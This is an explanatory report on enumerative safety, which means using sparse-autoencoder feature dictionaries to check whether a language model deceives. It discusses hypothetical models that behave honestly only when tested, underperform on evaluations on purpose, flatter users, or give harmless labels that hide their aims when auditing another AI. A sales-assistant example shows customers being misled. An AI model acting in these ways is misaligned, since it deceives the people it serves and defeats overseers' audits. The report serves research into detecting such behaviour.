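# Enumerative safety: can a list of a model's features show whether it is aligned?

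## What a feature dictionary is

Enumerative safety is a proposal to check neural networks, especially the large language models behind chatbots, by listing everything they represent. Proponents argue that auditors who had a complete list and understood every item on it could search it for deception or dangerous goals. The proposal is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. In practice, the list is a *feature dictionary*, which researchers obtain by training a second, simpler network on the internal states of the first.

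Testing a model's behaviour is easier than looking inside it, but supports a weaker claim. If a model answers ten thousand test questions honestly, the testers can say that it behaved well in those ten thousand cases. "It does not deceive" is an *alignment verdict*, a claim about the model as a whole that covers every situation it will ever meet, including those nobody thought to test and those in which the model can tell that nobody is checking. Unless the testers can make a test look exactly like real use, a model that is honest only when tested will leave the same test record as one that is always honest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists deliberate underperformance on evaluations and dishonest flattery of a user's beliefs among the behaviours that such tests may miss. This is why researchers are interested in looking inside the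 model.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model has a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the *activations*. A list of 512 numbers gives the token a position in a 512-dimensional space, which we can picture as an arrow, or vector, from the origin. At some points in the network, each number is the output of one *neuron*, a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function.

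A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so an observer learns little from seeing it fire, and reading a layer neuron by neuron mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a very small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known image-recognition network contains a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

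Most work on dictionaries assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Under this assumption, the length of the activation vector along a direction gives the strength of the concept, and the vectors for concepts that are present together add. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the assumption, that networks represent some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts this way. Many experiments support the weak version, but others have contradicted the strong version for some models.

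Treating features as directions also helps to explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied the hypothesis that networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Because the directions overlap a little, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, an effect called *interference*. If each feature is absent from most inputs, however, neighbours seldom occur together, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out much of the interference.

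Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by training a tiny one to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network never learned more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

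Superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition and still got polysemantic neurons, because such neurons can reduce prediction loss. Suppose a network has one on/off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features. The group concluded that redesigning the model would not produce neurons that each represent one feature, and instead decomposed the activations of ordinary models after training.

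### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers build a feature dictionary with a *sparse autoencoder*, a two-layer network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts. They train it on activation vectors recorded while the model reads ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of these vectors.

Write *x* for one activation vector, a list of *D* numbers. The autoencoder has *n* *entries*, with *n* usually much larger than *D*. Each entry *i* has a direction dᵢ, an arrow of length 1 in the same *D*-dimensional space as *x*, and the *n* directions together are the *dictionary*. The first layer, the encoder, computes how strongly each entry fires:

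fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of *D* learned weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. The learned constant cᵢ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. An entry fires when fᵢ is above zero. The second layer, the decoder, then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions in proportion to these strengths:

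x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The rebuilt vector is x̂, and *b* is a learned offset, the same for every input. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions so as to make the following loss small on average over the recorded vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the squared-error term is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. The sparsity term penalizes firing in proportion to its total amount, with a strength λ that the researchers choose. Fixing the directions at length 1 prevents training from reducing this penalty without changing x̂, which it could otherwise do by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

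Training penalises active entries because, when a dictionary has more entries than dimensions, many different combinations of directions add up to the same vector, and squared error alone does not distinguish between them. The penalty favours combinations with few active entries, which is what we would expect to find if the model's own features are sparse.

A layer with only two numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model stores three features there, A, B and C, in the directions

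d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8),

and suppose the autoencoder has found exactly these three. Let its offset and constants be zero and its encoder weights w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1.25) and w₃ = (0, −1.25). If only A is present, at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). Entry 1 fires at 2, the others stay at zero, and the rebuilt vector is (2, 0), with no error. B or C alone comes out equally well.

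Let A be present at strength 2 and B at strength 1, so that x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.4, 0.8). The encoder gives 1.4 for entry 1, 1 for entry 2, and −1 for entry 3, which ReLU turns into zero. The rebuilt vector is 1.4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.8). The error is (0.6, 0), and its squared length is 0.36, about 14% of the squared length of x. The right two entries fired, but A registers at 1.4 instead of 2 because of interference from B, whose direction points partly against A's.

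Whether this result has a lower loss than the true strengths of 2 and 1 depends on λ. At λ = 0.1 the result has a loss of 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, while the true strengths would have a loss of only 0.30, so further training would move the result towards them. At λ = 1 the result has a loss of 2.76 and the true strengths 3.00, so the less accurate answer has the lower loss. The same vector also equals 3.2d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃ exactly, with all three entries firing. The sparsity term is meant to rule out solutions like this, and it does at both values of λ.

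Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 entries fired on each token, which for the largest dictionary is fewer than one in 100,000.

### Labels, steering, probes and circuits

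Training produces directions without names. To give an entry a *label*, researchers collect texts on which it fires, usually those on which it fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Dictionaries can have thousands or millions of entries, so researchers use a language model to do this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), a language model reads sample texts and writes a description of the entry. It then uses only the description to predict how strongly the entry will fire on other texts, and the correlation between predicted and actual firing is the label's score. Scores varied widely among the first five entries in one of the paper's dictionaries. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed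 by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that the entry tended to fire slightly less where the model predicted it would fire more. A dictionary together with its labels is a *catalogue*.

Even so, entries are much easier to read than neurons. In Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the 2023 work, a blinded human judge rated the entries much more interpretable. Templeton and colleagues checked whether the dictionary had simply rediscovered neurons, and found that for 82% of the entries they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry.

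An entry's label can be wrong in two ways, because the entry may fire where the concept is absent or fail to fire where it is present. Bricken and colleagues tested for both errors in an entry they had labelled as Arabic script, which was easy to test because the script has its own characters. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The entry still missed several cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different entry fired. Abstract concepts can't be tested as neatly. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade, from 0 to 3, how well a label fitted the text on which the entry fired, and the labels of the entries they chose as examples scored well where those entries fired strongly. They had much more trouble measuring how often an entry failed to fire where its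 concept was present, because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about, say, betrayal.

Texts that strongly activate a feature can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which people interpreted the same direction quite differently depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Arbitrary directions often yield plausible descriptions too.

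For that reason, researchers also test what an entry does. In *steering*, they turn it up or down while the model is running and watch the output. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another entry fired on errors in code in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they turned it up to three times its maximum, the model produced a false error message for a correct program. When they set it far below zero, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault.

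These results are striking, and they come from intervening on the model itself, which provides evidence that reading example texts cannot. But the bridge experiment set the direction to ten times its highest recorded value, which does not happen in normal use, so it shows more about what the direction can cause than about what it ordinarily contributes. Removing an entry at its everyday strength is a gentler test. When Bricken and colleagues did this with the Arabic entry, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, as expected from the entry's label.

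A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one concept they have chosen in advance. To train a probe for deception, they need examples already labeled as deceptive or honest. Probes can therefore find only concepts that researchers already thought to look for. A probe's success shows that the activations carry information correlated with the concept, which the model may or may not use. A dictionary doesn't require researchers to choose concepts in advance, which is much of its appeal to an auditor worried about something unforeseen.

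A *circuit* is a set of features, together with the weights between them, that jointly carry out a computation. It describes how some features give rise to others, whereas the dictionary lists the features present at one point in the model. For example, Cunningham and colleagues took a feature that fires inside parentheses and helps to predict the closing parenthesis, and searched earlier layers for the features that activate it. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task and still be a poor guide to what the model does on any single input.

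### Features of the model and entries of the dictionary

Much of the literature uses "feature" for two different things. Templeton and colleagues use it for the units of the autoencoder's hidden layer. Others call those units "latents" to avoid confusion. For example, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) keeps "feature" for a property of the model that a latent may capture. In this report, a *feature* is something the model itself represents, and an *entry* is an item an autoencoder learned while lowering its loss.

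Researchers do not agree on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. They found "any function of the input" too broad, since an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify. "Any property a human can understand" would exclude too much, because a network that predicts protein structures may well track a chemical pattern nobody has named. They used the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) prefer to define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors.

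Cunningham and colleagues suppose that a model's activations are sparse combinations of unknown true directions, and they want a dictionary in which every true direction has an entry pointing almost the same way. The toy calculation above met this goal by assumption, since A, B and C were given at the start. With a real model, only *x* is available, and the loss has no term that compares an entry with a true feature.

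A dictionary's entries may not match the model's features one to one. Some features may have no entry, and some entries may have no feature behind them. The autoencoder learns from activations on a particular body of text, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that its entries could in theory reflect patterns in the text that play no part in the model's working. Their removal test was meant to rule this out for the Arabic entry. One feature may also be split into several entries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a model with a single feature for punctuation whose dictionary has separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. The sparsity penalty can also merge features. If colour and shape often occur together, one entry for "red triangle" incurs a smaller penalty than two entries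 firing at once, even if the model represents "red" and "triangle" separately.

It can also be hard to tell whether two entries stand for the same feature. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when the dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, two entries can point in the same direction but never fire on the same input, or point at right angles but always fire together. Comparing directions could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing firing patterns.

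Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they reported one piece of evidence for the first view. They trained a second small model from a different random starting point, fitted a dictionary to it, and found an entry for Arabic script whose firing correlated at 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic-script entry. Arabic script is a favourable case because it is sharply defined and common in any large sample of the web. It is much harder to say whether the same would hold for a concept like deception.

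## The argument for listing every feature

Safety researchers wanted a complete list of a model's features before anyone knew how to make one. Elhage and colleagues argued for it near the end of their 2022 paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought it was unclear how anyone could show this, but saw the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" as a promising tool. The paper's contribution statement credits Nelson Elhage with recognising the potential importance of "enumerative safety", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with articulating it further.

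A year later, Cunningham and colleagues ended their paper on sparse autoencoders by describing enumerative safety as an ambitious dream of the field that would guarantee a model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. Elhage and colleagues had claimed less, expecting the list to be "a significant step towards" ruling out certain circuits and to cover the network's behaviour only "in a sense".

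### Why tests cannot establish "never"

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the 2022 paper, returned to the argument in an informal essay, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He wrote that safety needs claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally deals with averages over some population of inputs.

The difference matters even when the test results are perfect. Suppose testers draw 10,000 questions at random from the same source as real use, and the model answers all of them honestly. They can say with 95% confidence that it answers dishonestly less than about 0.03% of the time, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing. At a rate of 0.03%, 100 million conversations would still include 30,000 dishonest ones. The bound also applies only to questions from that source, but a verdict on alignment has to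 cover all other questions too.

Olah thought the task might be slightly easier because perhaps only deliberate failures matter, so an honest mistake about a date would not count. But he added that it is very unclear how to express "deliberate" in a formal claim.

A list of features might help because a network has far fewer features than possible states. A network with only 100 features, each simply on or off, could be in 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. But it has only 100 features to inspect, and the weights that connect them are the same whatever the input. If a feature has no route through the weights to some part of the network, it cannot influence that part on any input. Auditors could then replace a claim about all inputs, which they can't check, with a long but possibly checkable claim about all features. Elhage and colleagues describe this as having a "universal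 quantifier", the logician's term for "for all", over the basic units of the network's computation. In real networks, few weights are exactly zero, so auditors would usually have to argue that an influence was too weak to matter.

Three months before the essay, Olah (2023) described the idea in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do some particular thing in any situation it could be in. His best guess at how to get there was to show that no feature contributes to the model deliberately doing it. He called this aim "kind of crazy" and said the field was nowhere near being able to make such a statement. In the essay, he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

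Elhage and colleagues also hoped that a full list would catch "unknown unknowns", safety problems nobody has thought of. Going through every feature, unlike training a probe, may turn up one that nobody was looking for. For example, Olah's group found neurons in an image-recognition network that fired when one side of an image patch was full of fine detail and the other side was smooth. The group did not understand these neurons at first, but later realised that such contrasts are common at the edges of objects, for instance where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Probably nobody would have thought to train a probe for this.

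Probes can also mislead researchers who have guessed wrong about which features a model has. Olah gives the example of an image model that has a dog-head detector at one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes at the layer before. A probe for dog heads will do well on the earlier layer, because a snout, fur and eyes together predict a dog head, even though that layer may have no dog-head feature. He takes this as a reason to start from the network's small parts and work upwards, since researchers can easily find evidence for a concept they expect, whether or not the network has it. A probe for deception could likewise succeed by picking up several things that usually accompany deception.

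### A claim about circuits

The list alone would not show that a model does not deceive. Elhage and colleagues point out in a footnote that a model which needs to represent the world will also represent bad behaviour. A model that can summarise a crime novel or recognise a scam email needs some representation of deception. Auditors who found no deception feature in a capable model would therefore probably have missed it. Elhage and colleagues suggest a subtler claim, that none of the deception features takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. They do not specify these circuits, but the obvious candidates are the ones that determine what the model tells the person it is talking to.

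The argument's first premise is that a model deliberately deceives only if one of its deception features takes part in a circuit that chooses its statements. The second is that none of its deception features does. If both are true, the model never deliberately deceives, whatever the input. Auditors need the complete list of features to assert the second premise, because a deception feature they have not found could take part in one of these circuits. The first premise is an assumption about what deliberate deception consists of, and no list of features can establish it.

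In his talk, Olah compared a trained network to a compiled computer program whose source code nobody has. Features correspond roughly to the program's variables, and he regards the weights as its code. For instance, the weights of a car detector in an image model make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Researchers have to identify the features first, because they can't interpret those weights until they know that one input detects windows and another detects wheels. But someone who had only the names of a program's variables could not say what the program would do, and auditors with only a list of features would have much the same problem.

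### Listing features and undoing superposition

If a network had no superposition and its features lined up with its neurons, listing the features would be easy, because going through the neurons would cover them all. Elhage and colleagues observed that, conversely, knowing the direction of every feature would make it possible to undo superposition. Someone with those directions could work out from a layer's activations, with high probability, which features were active and how strongly. They would use compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a shorter list of mixtures. The result would be the activations of a larger, imaginary network in which every feature has its own neuron. The encoder in the sparse autoencoder example did this on a small scale when it turned two numbers into strengths for three features.

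For this reason Elhage and colleagues use "solution to superposition" for any method that lets researchers list all the features, whether it trains a network without superposition, analyses an ordinary network afterwards, or combines the two. They argue that other kinds of interpretability also depend on such a solution. With one, researchers could describe the activations for a picture of a dog's head as a floppy ear, short golden fur and a snout, and read the weights as connections between features they understand.

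Even simple safety checks are unreliable while features overlap. An auditor might flag any input whose activations point in roughly the same direction as earlier examples of deception, using the cosine of the angle between them as a score. If the directions for deception and poetry are 60 degrees apart, an input that activates only the poetry feature would score 0.5 for deception, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. If the auditor could unfold the activations into the larger network, the two features would have separate neurons and the false reading would disappear.

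In February 2023, Olah named superposition and scale as the two main obstacles to the plan, and said that superposition worried him more. He argued that until researchers can undo it, some rarely active feature could lie in a direction nobody has examined and make the model behave completely differently. In October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries for a very small language model, Olah said that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem.

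Listing every feature would be very hard to engineer. Elhage and colleagues had estimated that, for a truly large model, researchers might start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and have to factor it into something a thousand or more times larger. Enumerative safety also needs more than the result that encouraged Olah. Bricken and colleagues had shown that a dictionary can contain many entries that people can read, but not that it contains all of the model's features.

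### How anyone could read so many entries

Even a complete dictionary would be of little use if nobody could read it. At one minute per entry and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 280 years to read the 34 million entries in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Elhage and colleagues expect features to be very numerous, because a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. Olah said that language models know who he is, although he guessed his name might appear only once in a hundred million tokens or more.

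Olah's main hope was that features would turn out to be organised. A database with millions of rows can be easy to understand if every row follows the same pattern. In image models, researchers found *feature families*, groups of features that differ only in some variable such as orientation, size or colour. The weights connecting these features vary in the same regular way. Language models seem to have something similar, since Anthropic's researchers found neurons for particular tokens in particular languages. If a model had features for 1,000 tokens in each of 50 languages, an auditor could understand all 50,000 by understanding one rule with two variables. However, his examples come mostly from image models, and he acknowledged that superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models. A rule is also less useful for safety than for general understanding, because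 auditors making a claim about every feature would need to know that each member of the family follows the rule, and a dangerous feature might be the one that doesn't.

The weights may provide another way to organise features. Some image models have branches, parallel sections that exchange little information, and similar features tend to collect in the same branch. One branch may hold detectors for colour contrasts while another holds detectors for curves and fur. Researchers found much the same grouping in models without branches by analysing the strength of the connections between features in neighbouring layers. If features in language models could be grouped this way, auditors could study one group at a time. So far the method has worked in the early layers of image models but less well in later ones, and Olah said in his talk that researchers do not see the grouping in language models.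 He blames superposition, which works best when a network overlays unrelated features, and he expects the grouping to appear once researchers can undo superposition.

He also hoped for *universality*, meaning that the same features recur in different models. Researchers could then build something like a periodic table of features, and what they learned about a feature in one model would apply to others. There is good evidence that some features, such as curve detectors, recur across image models.

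Researchers can also have a language model write the labels, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Olah thought there was a significant chance that this would prove very important, because AI is improving fast and interpretability may have to improve with it. But he preferred that people do the analysis themselves, if possible. He mentioned the four colour theorem, which mathematicians proved with a computer and which no person can check by reading the proof. His more practical worry was whether people could trust one AI system to audit another. A model that had learned to hide its aims could give a harmless label to the entry that would expose them. Olah thought there were probably ways around this, but many of them would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods. He suggested a compromise in which AI systems speed up the work and people verify the important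 parts.

### Five premises

The enumerative argument depends on five premises and fails if any of them is false. Elhage and colleagues and Olah did not set these premises out as a list.

1. The model has a definite list of features. "No deception feature takes part in circuit X" has a definite answer only if there is a fact about what the features are. If two dictionaries described a model equally well but divided it up differently, the statement could be true of one and false of the other, and auditors would have no obvious way to choose. Olah told his audience that he had no compelling definition of a feature. He thinks of it as a fundamental unit of the network's computation, which people may or may not understand, and he pointed out that mathematicians often work productively with a concept before they have settled its definition. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme.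 It is weaker support for an alignment verdict, which depends on the auditors having counted the right things.

2. Researchers can finish the list. A single exception refutes a claim about all features. If a model had a million features and the list contained 99% of them, 10,000 would be missing, and auditors could not say that none of those took part in deception. The missing ones are also likely to be rare, and a feature that matters only when the model has a chance to act unobserved might be very rare indeed. Researchers would need some way to tell that they had finished, too. Elhage and colleagues note that it is not easy to know how many features to look for in a network with superposition, and a footnote says that they often imagine an infinite number of features of ever smaller importance. If that picture is right, no list is ever complete, and auditors would have to show that everything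 below some cut-off is harmless.

3. Nothing that matters lies outside the list. A dictionary could contain every direction that stands for a feature and still leave out something the model uses, if the model represents some information in another form. Elhage and colleagues suspect that networks tend not to do this, but they called for experiments to check. Existing dictionaries also fail to rebuild a model's activations exactly. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that theirs did not capture all the information in a layer, and found that the model predicted text less well when it had to run on the rebuilt activations. Unless auditors know what the missing part does, they cannot rule out that it contributes to deception.

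4. The labels are correct, on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. Auditors would search the labels for signs of danger, so an entry with the wrong label might as well be missing. Cunningham and colleagues drew their example texts from 50,000 passages of 64 tokens each, about 3.2 million tokens in all, and based each label on only five of them. If an entry was active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 passages, they skipped it. That is a sensible economy for a study of typical entries, but an entry for some rare and dangerous situation could easily go without a label. An entry might also fire on one kind of text in the sample and on something quite different elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues made a related point about methods that explain a network only on a narrow range of inputs. To support claims about safety, they wrote, an explanation has to hold for the whole range of inputs and beyond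 it.

5. Facts about entries add up to a fact about the model's conduct. One entry might track whether anyone is checking the model's work, and another might favour answers that the user will like. Neither is a deception feature, but a model could mislead people through the two together. The textbook chapter CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, from a French AI safety centre, makes this objection to enumerative safety, arguing that high-level behaviours often drive risk where individual features do not. Olah's answer is that researchers can study circuits rigorously. For a small enough circuit, a statement about what it does becomes a matter of mathematical reasoning, and with sufficient effort people might break a statement about the whole model down into statements about circuits. He admits that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's overall behaviour.

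The deduction about deception needs the first three for the claim that "none of the features does", the fourth to identify the features that concern deception, and the fifth for the assumption that deliberate deception must involve one of them.

### What proponents claim now

Amodei, whom the 2022 paper credits with helping to develop the idea, has since described a more modest goal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of what a small model might contain. He then supposed that researchers knew all of a model's concepts and circuits, and asked, "So what?" He still saw a gap between that knowledge and any practical use of it.

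His long-run aspiration is a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He compares it to a doctor using an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribing a drug, and scanning again to see whether the treatment is working. He said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

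Doctors can find tumours without identifying every cell, and a dictionary that covers a small part of a model may likewise expose a serious fault. But if auditors find no problem using an incomplete list, they cannot guarantee that there is none, and Cunningham and colleagues had hoped for that guarantee. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues that rigorously proving the absence of deception circuits "seems incredibly hard", because researchers could always have missed one. Its author says that he used to hold the position he criticises, and he acknowledges that Amodei did not explicitly claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception.

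Anthropic's official statements are also cautious. In a 2024 post about safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use, Anthropic wrote that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. In its 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, Anthropic reports that interpretability has become an important part of how it assesses whether its models are aligned. For one of the goals, it is highly confident of achieving the parts that do not involve interpretability but only moderately confident of achieving the parts that do, partly because interpretability work on a new model may take longer than the company allows before release.

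## Views that reject a complete list or do without one

Some researchers have given up on a complete list of features because they doubt that a model has a fixed set that anyone could finish listing. Others leave that question aside, expect every list to stay incomplete, and treat such lists as one source of evidence among several.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith (2024) argues in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* that there may be no list to complete. Smith works on language models and sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's interpretability team, so he is criticising a programme he belongs to. The essay gives his own views. He thinks the programme rests on two assumptions that people often treat as one.

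One assumption behind a complete list is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents all or the vast majority of its features as directions. Smith thinks that the considerable evidence for the weak version, that some features are directions, does little to support the strong one. A sparse autoencoder can only return directions, so finding many of them does not show whether the model also keeps information in another form.

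The other assumption, which Smith calls monosemanticity, is that each direction stands for one thing that a person can understand on its own. Either assumption could be true without the other. A model might store everything as directions, many of which mean nothing to us, or it might use only concepts we understand but store some of them in a more complicated way. A large enough catalogue would describe the whole model only if both assumptions were true, a combination Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis.

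He is unsure how many researchers would defend the strong hypothesis if someone spelled it out, although his impression is that some do hold it. He points out that economists know people are not always rational but still rely on theories that assume they are. In the same way, a research plan can depend on the strong hypothesis even if nobody on the team believes it. His main example is the plan to check whether every feature is safe. Researchers also assume monosemanticity when they grade a dictionary by the share of its entries that people can explain from example texts.

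### Entries that make no sense on their own

Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "dog" or "greyhound" is simpler. He asks whether we would expect every feature in a human or insect mind to match a simple concept. If not, he sees no reason to expect it of an AI model.

Some useful variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. Smith's example is a loop counter. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a number that goes up by one each time, and stops when the number reaches ten. The counter has a precise function, but it does not stand for anything in the program's input or output, and only someone who understood the program could say what it was for.

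Suppose a language model had an entry of this kind, which tracked how many steps of a problem the model had worked through before producing its next token. It might activate on a family tree, a train timetable and a proof in geometry. A labeller looking for what these texts have in common would probably write something vague or wrong. Smith says that models could well contain such counters, though he does not claim that anyone has found one. He thinks that ruling them out would require the very strong claim that models can perform only shallow computations between one token and the next.

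An auditor who relies on a label also assumes that the entry means the same thing wherever it fires. Smith, paraphrasing the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, argues that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and that this use may vary. He had been studying how small models from the Pythia family handle relative clauses, as in "the keys that the man lost are here", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. Various entries seemed to track whether the noun was singular or plural. But when he looked at the texts that activated these entries most strongly across the whole dataset, many seemed to have a more specific role. An auditor with labels based on those texts would not have known that the entries tracked singular and plural in this circuit.

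Defenders of the catalogue could label each feature by its effects as well as by the texts that activate it. This would help when a feature has the same effect in every circuit. If its effect varies between circuits, auditors would need a separate label for each circuit it takes part in, and they could not write those labels before they knew the circuits. But the enumerative plan assumes that researchers identify the features first and then use them to understand the circuits.

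Even a correct label may explain little. Saying that a model recognises Arabic with its Arabic feature doesn't explain how it does so. Two features could both have the label "Arabic" even if one responds only to the letters of the alphabet and the other responds to Arabic grammar as well. They would probably behave differently on Persian text, which uses much the same script.

Smith does not expect larger dictionaries to remove these difficulties. A large enough dictionary could have an entry for every piece of data in its training sample, and researchers would learn nothing from it. Well before that point, it might give separate entries to combinations of features, such as each pairing of a colour with a shape. He compares this with Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", in which a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name and cannot see why this is the opposite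 of a number system. He adds that early AI programs built from hand-written rules failed for reasons other than having too few rules.

### Rules written nowhere in the system

Smith takes another objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose essay *Styles of Mental Representation* argues against the idea that there is no computation without representation. A system represents something *explicitly* if some identifiable part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something *tacitly* if it behaves as though it knows that thing, although no part of it stands for it.

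A chess player who pictures the board still has to find a legal move on the imagined board, which is more or less the same problem. If every step needed another inner representation to guide it, the explanation would never end, so at some point the player must simply be disposed to move correctly. A network could move knights correctly by looking up a stored rule, but it could also do so through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, none of which is a feature for how knights move.

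Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers can read some judgements about a position from the network. But suppose the program chooses a move because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions on average. It must record the chosen move somewhere, but it may not record the reasons anywhere, except in the sense that the whole system embodies them. Similarly, a bacterium pursues reproduction effectively through many separate behaviours, though nothing inside it represents reproduction as a goal.

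On this view, circuits may come first, and features may be by-products that circuits sometimes produce. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant on the number of sales it makes. The assistant might learn to mention a product's strengths first, answer questions about faults by asking what the customer needs, and round delivery times down, along with dozens of similar habits. An auditor looking for deception could have a catalogue that lists every one of these habits under a correct label but has no entry for deceiving customers, because the model has no such feature.

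The alignment verdict could still be true under Olah's restriction to deliberate failures, because if nothing in the model represents deceiving customers, perhaps it does not deceive them deliberately. But customers would then have less protection than they would suppose. Smith, following Dennett, thinks that whether a system internally represents a goal may matter little for predicting its behaviour. We can predict a calculator's answers by treating it as doing arithmetic, whatever its internal workings.

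Smith's examples show that tacit representation is possible, but not that language models rely on it. He would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. There was also little direct evidence against the strong hypothesis when he wrote. In the discussion under the essay, he noted that the stronger versions seem to predict a true set of features on which a wide enough dictionary should converge, and that he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. One commenter, who had tested steering on many concepts, reported that it worked poorly for many of them and considered this weak evidence against the strong version. Current methods also cannot easily distinguish a feature that is not a direction from a direction that people fail to understand.

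### Dictionaries without the strong hypothesis

Smith accepts that dictionaries have worked, which is the natural objection to his view. He says sparse autoencoders can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false, and that the weak version together with superposition is probably enough.

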